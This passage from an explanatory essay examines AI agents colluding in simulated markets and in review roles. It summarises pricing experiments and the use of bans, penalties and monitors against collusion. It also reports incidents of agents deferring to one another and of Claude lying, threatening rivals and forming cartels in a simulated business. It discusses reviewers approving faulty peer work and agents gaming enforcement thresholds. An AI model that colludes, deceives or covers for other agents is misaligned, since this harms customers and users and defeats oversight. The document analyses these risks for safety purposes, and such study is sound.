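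The moral objective predicts the opposite of these results, which look encouraging for moral training. In the quantity game above, agents would charge 3/7, exactly as with λ = 1, if they gave equal weight to their expected payoff and to what they would earn if the rival acted as they did. In the market used by Lu and colleagues, the same objective gives a one-round equilibrium price of about 1.71, more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The monopoly price maximizes what a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price, and neither part of the objective includes the customers' payoffs.

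Lu and colleagues regard the moral agents' low prices under the competitive prompt as consistent with a preference for conduct that everyone could adopt. But if both sellers charge less than the competitive price, both earn less, so the objective used to create the training examples gives them no reason to price that low. Fine-tuning may have taught the agents something broader than this objective, such as a general association between morality and fair prices. The moral agents also changed their prices little once they had settled, so their average price may partly reflect where they happened to settle.

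That rigidity had a disadvantage when a moral agent faced a selfish one. Under the collusive prompt, the moral agent held its price steady, which let the selfish agent keep a high price and earn more. Both charged more than a pair of moral agents did.

The choice of prompt affected prices about as much as the fine-tuning did. Switching from the competitive to the collusive prompt raised average prices by 0.17 to 0.31, depending on the agent and its rival. Replacing two original GPT-4o agents with two moral ones lowered average prices by 0.20 under the collusive prompt and 0.09 under the competitive one. The ranking is tentative because each pair of identical agents had only three runs. The study gives a reason to test trained preferences in markets before relying on them, since a preference that looks moral in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not extend to customers.

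### Conditions that weaken collusion

A cartel depends on each member expecting to gain more from future cooperation than from cheating now. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sellers differ in ways that affect this comparison. Most of the agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The experimenters made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over different periods. In a separate test, they gave one agent less access to its rival's past prices.

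| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
| A language-model agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language-model agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
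| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting, since it gives little weight to the price war that follows. An agent that can't see its rival's prices has trouble detecting a price cut, so it can't credibly threaten to punish one. Q-learners did not recognise the price signals that language models used to suggest cooperation.

Not every difference between sellers reduced collusion. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so collusion was about as strong as between equals. Adding a third seller delayed agreement but led to even higher prices. Prices came close to the competitive level only with five sellers.

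Regular contact with the same rival can raise prices even when agents cannot punish each other. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained groups of four agents that set prices by Q-learning. In some runs, each agent always faced the same rival. In others, the experimenters randomly re-paired the agents about every 50 rounds on average. Keeping the same rival raised average profits during training by 27 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits (95 per cent interval 20 to 35 per cent). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs.

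In half of the runs, agents could not see their rival's prices, so they could not respond to a price cut. Permanent pairs still reached higher prices in these runs, and the difference lasted until training ended. When agents could see their rival's prices, the difference shrank as training went on.

Arslan and colleagues suggest that when the same two learners always meet, their prices can drift upwards together. When one tries a high price, the other sells more at whatever price it is charging and learns to value that price more. Only about half of the predictions they based on this explanation were correct in direction, so the cause remains uncertain.

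The result affects how regulators should look for collusion. A common test, which Calvano and colleagues used, forces one agent to cut its price and checks whether its rival retaliates. This test misses high prices that don't depend on threats. It can also raise false alarms, because an agent that is only making its best response to a cheaper rival will lower its price too. Arslan and colleagues found that these ordinary responses accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment when the rival could see the cut. Another test, which checks whether an agent could have earned more by charging less, detected most of the high prices that the retaliation test would miss.

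A marketplace that assigns sellers to buyers could regularly change which sellers compete with each other, although this is impossible where location determines who competes. It may also work less well for language models. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 charged more when their rival stayed the same and the prompt left out the rival's price, but two other model families showed no such effect.

A single seller outside the arrangement may be enough to disrupt it. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analysed a market where the cheapest of N sellers wins every sale and the highest possible price is 1. They assumed that AI sellers have reached an equilibrium, and that one then hands its pricing to a person who uses a "no-regret" strategy. Such a strategy does almost as well over time as the best single price would have done. If the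 seller's earlier profit was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most

(1 + ln N)/N.

The proof relies on a no-regret seller capturing a substantial share of the profit whenever prices stay high. If prices stayed high after the switch, the seller could have earned more by switching earlier, so the original arrangement would not have been an equilibrium. The guarantee is strong in large markets but weak in small ones. The limit is 0.06 for 100 sellers and 0.33 for ten, but 0.85 for two. The guarantee also fails if the AI agents can adapt to the switch.

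Patience, visible histories and regular partners also sustain useful cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An operator that removes them to prevent collusion may therefore lose cooperation that harms nobody. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling collusion from harmless cooperation the "boundary problem".

### Prohibitions and penalties

An operator can also forbid collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with enforced rules in a market where two firms produced two goods. Firms in such a market can collude by each concentrating on a different good, which gives each a near-monopoly. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language-model agents did this without communicating when each had lower costs for a different good.

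The experimenters ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements. In the first, agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a fixed text prohibiting collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and could warn them, fine them between 35 and 100 per cent of a round's profits, or suspend them. It also reported their status to them each round and let them earn relief from penalties by changing their behaviour.

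The collusion score ranged from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceeded their levels in the one-round equilibrium.

| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference on average, and its effect varied between models. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion in their pricing game. The two studies used different games and measures, so an operator can't assume a ban that works in one market will work in another.

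Pairing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion by itself. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models, including those pairs, but the program had to act often. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty.

The improvement may look larger than it was, because the program penalised nearly the same patterns that were used to calculate the collusion score. The firms had reason to stop them whether or not customers benefited. Their total profit was 16 per cent lower than without rules, but part of the difference was due to fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

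For agents that are still learning, a designer can put the penalty into the reward. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learning agents for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, approaching zero at large penalties. This method shapes the reward for the benefit of outsiders without requiring the agent to know how much its customers gain.

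Another approach rewards agents for exposing a cartel. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first member that confesses, and Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents. A prosocial weight can undermine this. Suppose two colluding agents each face a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 10. An agent that reports the collusion avoids its own expected fine of 2 but makes its partner's fine certain, which raises the pair's total expected fines from 4 to 10. A selfish agent would report, but an agent whose W contains only the two of them stays silent once λ exceeds 1/3.

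### Agents that check one another

The same problem arises whenever one agent's job is to judge another. Suppose a reviewing agent receives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the agent that did the work receives 3 if the reviewer approves it. If the work is faulty, rejecting it gives the reviewer 1 and the pair a total of 1, while approving it gives the reviewer 0 and the pair 3. If W contains only the two agents, the reviewer approves the faulty work whenever λ is above 1/2. If W also includes the user, who would lose 10 by relying on the work, approval brings the total to −7 and the reviewer rejects the work at any λ.

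Agents that compete so that a user can compare their answers or offers face the same conflict. Keeping them separate protects the user only if no agent puts another's success first. Cooperation that defeats the comparison is collusion, even if no money changes hands.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked separately put their own results at risk to help the group, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents as subagents, which carry out tasks for other agents, made them more likely to defer to one another. If habits of cooperation can carry over in this way, a weight on fellow agents' rewards that is useful in teams might also carry over to reviews, where it is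 dangerous.

Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. This makes the monitor and the agents less likely to go wrong in the same way at the same time, but it doesn't remove an incentive to collude, as the mixed pairs in the market experiments show.

Training agents to compete instead is also unsafe, because they can learn to collude as a way of winning, without any concern for their partners. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training for business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either.

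### Counting users and the public

The most direct remedy for an incomplete W is to add the people it leaves out. In the quantity game, this works even though W still includes the rival's profit, because customers lose more from a higher price than the firms gain. The harm therefore comes from omitting people who bear the losses, not from concern for other agents in itself.

An agent needs some way to estimate outsiders' welfare. For customers, it can make a rough estimate from sales data without knowing the whole demand formula. Suppose total sales rise from 0.6 to 0.7 when the price falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Customers save 0.1 on each of the 0.6 units they would have bought anyway, a gain of 0.06. The additional units bring a gain between 0 and 0.1 each, or about 0.005 altogether. Consumer surplus therefore rises by about 0.065, while the firms' combined profit falls by 0.03.

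A real seller usually sees only its own sales, however, and may mistake customers who switched from a rival for new ones. Sales also measure willingness to pay, which gives more weight to richer customers and misleads if customers don't understand what they are buying. Harm to people who buy nothing, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory, doesn't appear in sales.

Asking people how satisfied they are creates another problem, because an agent rewarded for satisfied customers might learn to persuade them instead of serving them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a similar finding that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong or misleading answers more persuasive. Where nobody can measure an effect well, a rule against the harmful action may be safer than including an estimate of the effect in W.

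Owners must also be willing to use the broader objective. In the quantity game they have a surprising reason to do so, provided the agents know each other's objectives:

| Owner's agent | Owner's profit against a selfish agent | Owner's profit against the same kind of agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| λ = 1, W counts firms only | 0.080 | 0.122 |
| λ = 1, W includes customers | 0.125 | 0.080 |

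An agent whose W includes customers produces more than a selfish one, and a selfish rival responds by producing less. The first agent's owner earns 0.125 instead of 0.111, and the rival's profit falls to 0.063. If both owners can choose either kind of agent, each does best to include customers whatever the other does. Each then earns 0.08, and the price is 1/5. The owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting means including customers, which benefits the public.

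An owner's incentive to choose an agent that cares about customers depends on the kind of competition. If firms set prices instead of quantities, a rival usually answers a low price by lowering its own, and the owner of the agent that cares about customers loses. Even when firms set quantities, owners would earn more if both chose agents that care only about the two firms. The incentive is therefore too unreliable to replace competition law.

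### Limiting concern by role

A designer can also make an agent's concern for others depend on its job. Two programming agents on the same team might be rewarded partly for each other's success, while the agent that reviews their code is rewarded only for accurate verdicts. Competing sellers would get no reward for each other's profits.

Removing concern between rivals is easier than estimating everyone's welfare, but it leaves them selfish, and selfish rivals can still collude. The operator therefore also needs enforceable rules or changes to the market.

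If concern for customers replaces concern for the rival, its weight must be chosen carefully. In the quantity game, adding half of consumer surplus to each firm's profit brings the price down to cost, and a larger weight makes the firms sell at a loss. When W includes everyone, no value of λ makes them sell at a loss, because their losses reduce W.

Role limits also depend on agents keeping their roles separate. Copies of one model may write code and later review it, and the behaviour they learn in one role may persist in the other. After the July incident, OpenAI began building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This training addresses which agents a model obeys, but a reviewer can also be too lenient without receiving any instruction.

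A developer could test for that leniency by giving a reviewer equally faulty work from a former teammate, a copy of itself and an unrelated agent, then comparing how often the reviewer approves each. A higher approval rate for teammates or copies would show that the limit had failed, even if the reviewer's overall accuracy looked good.
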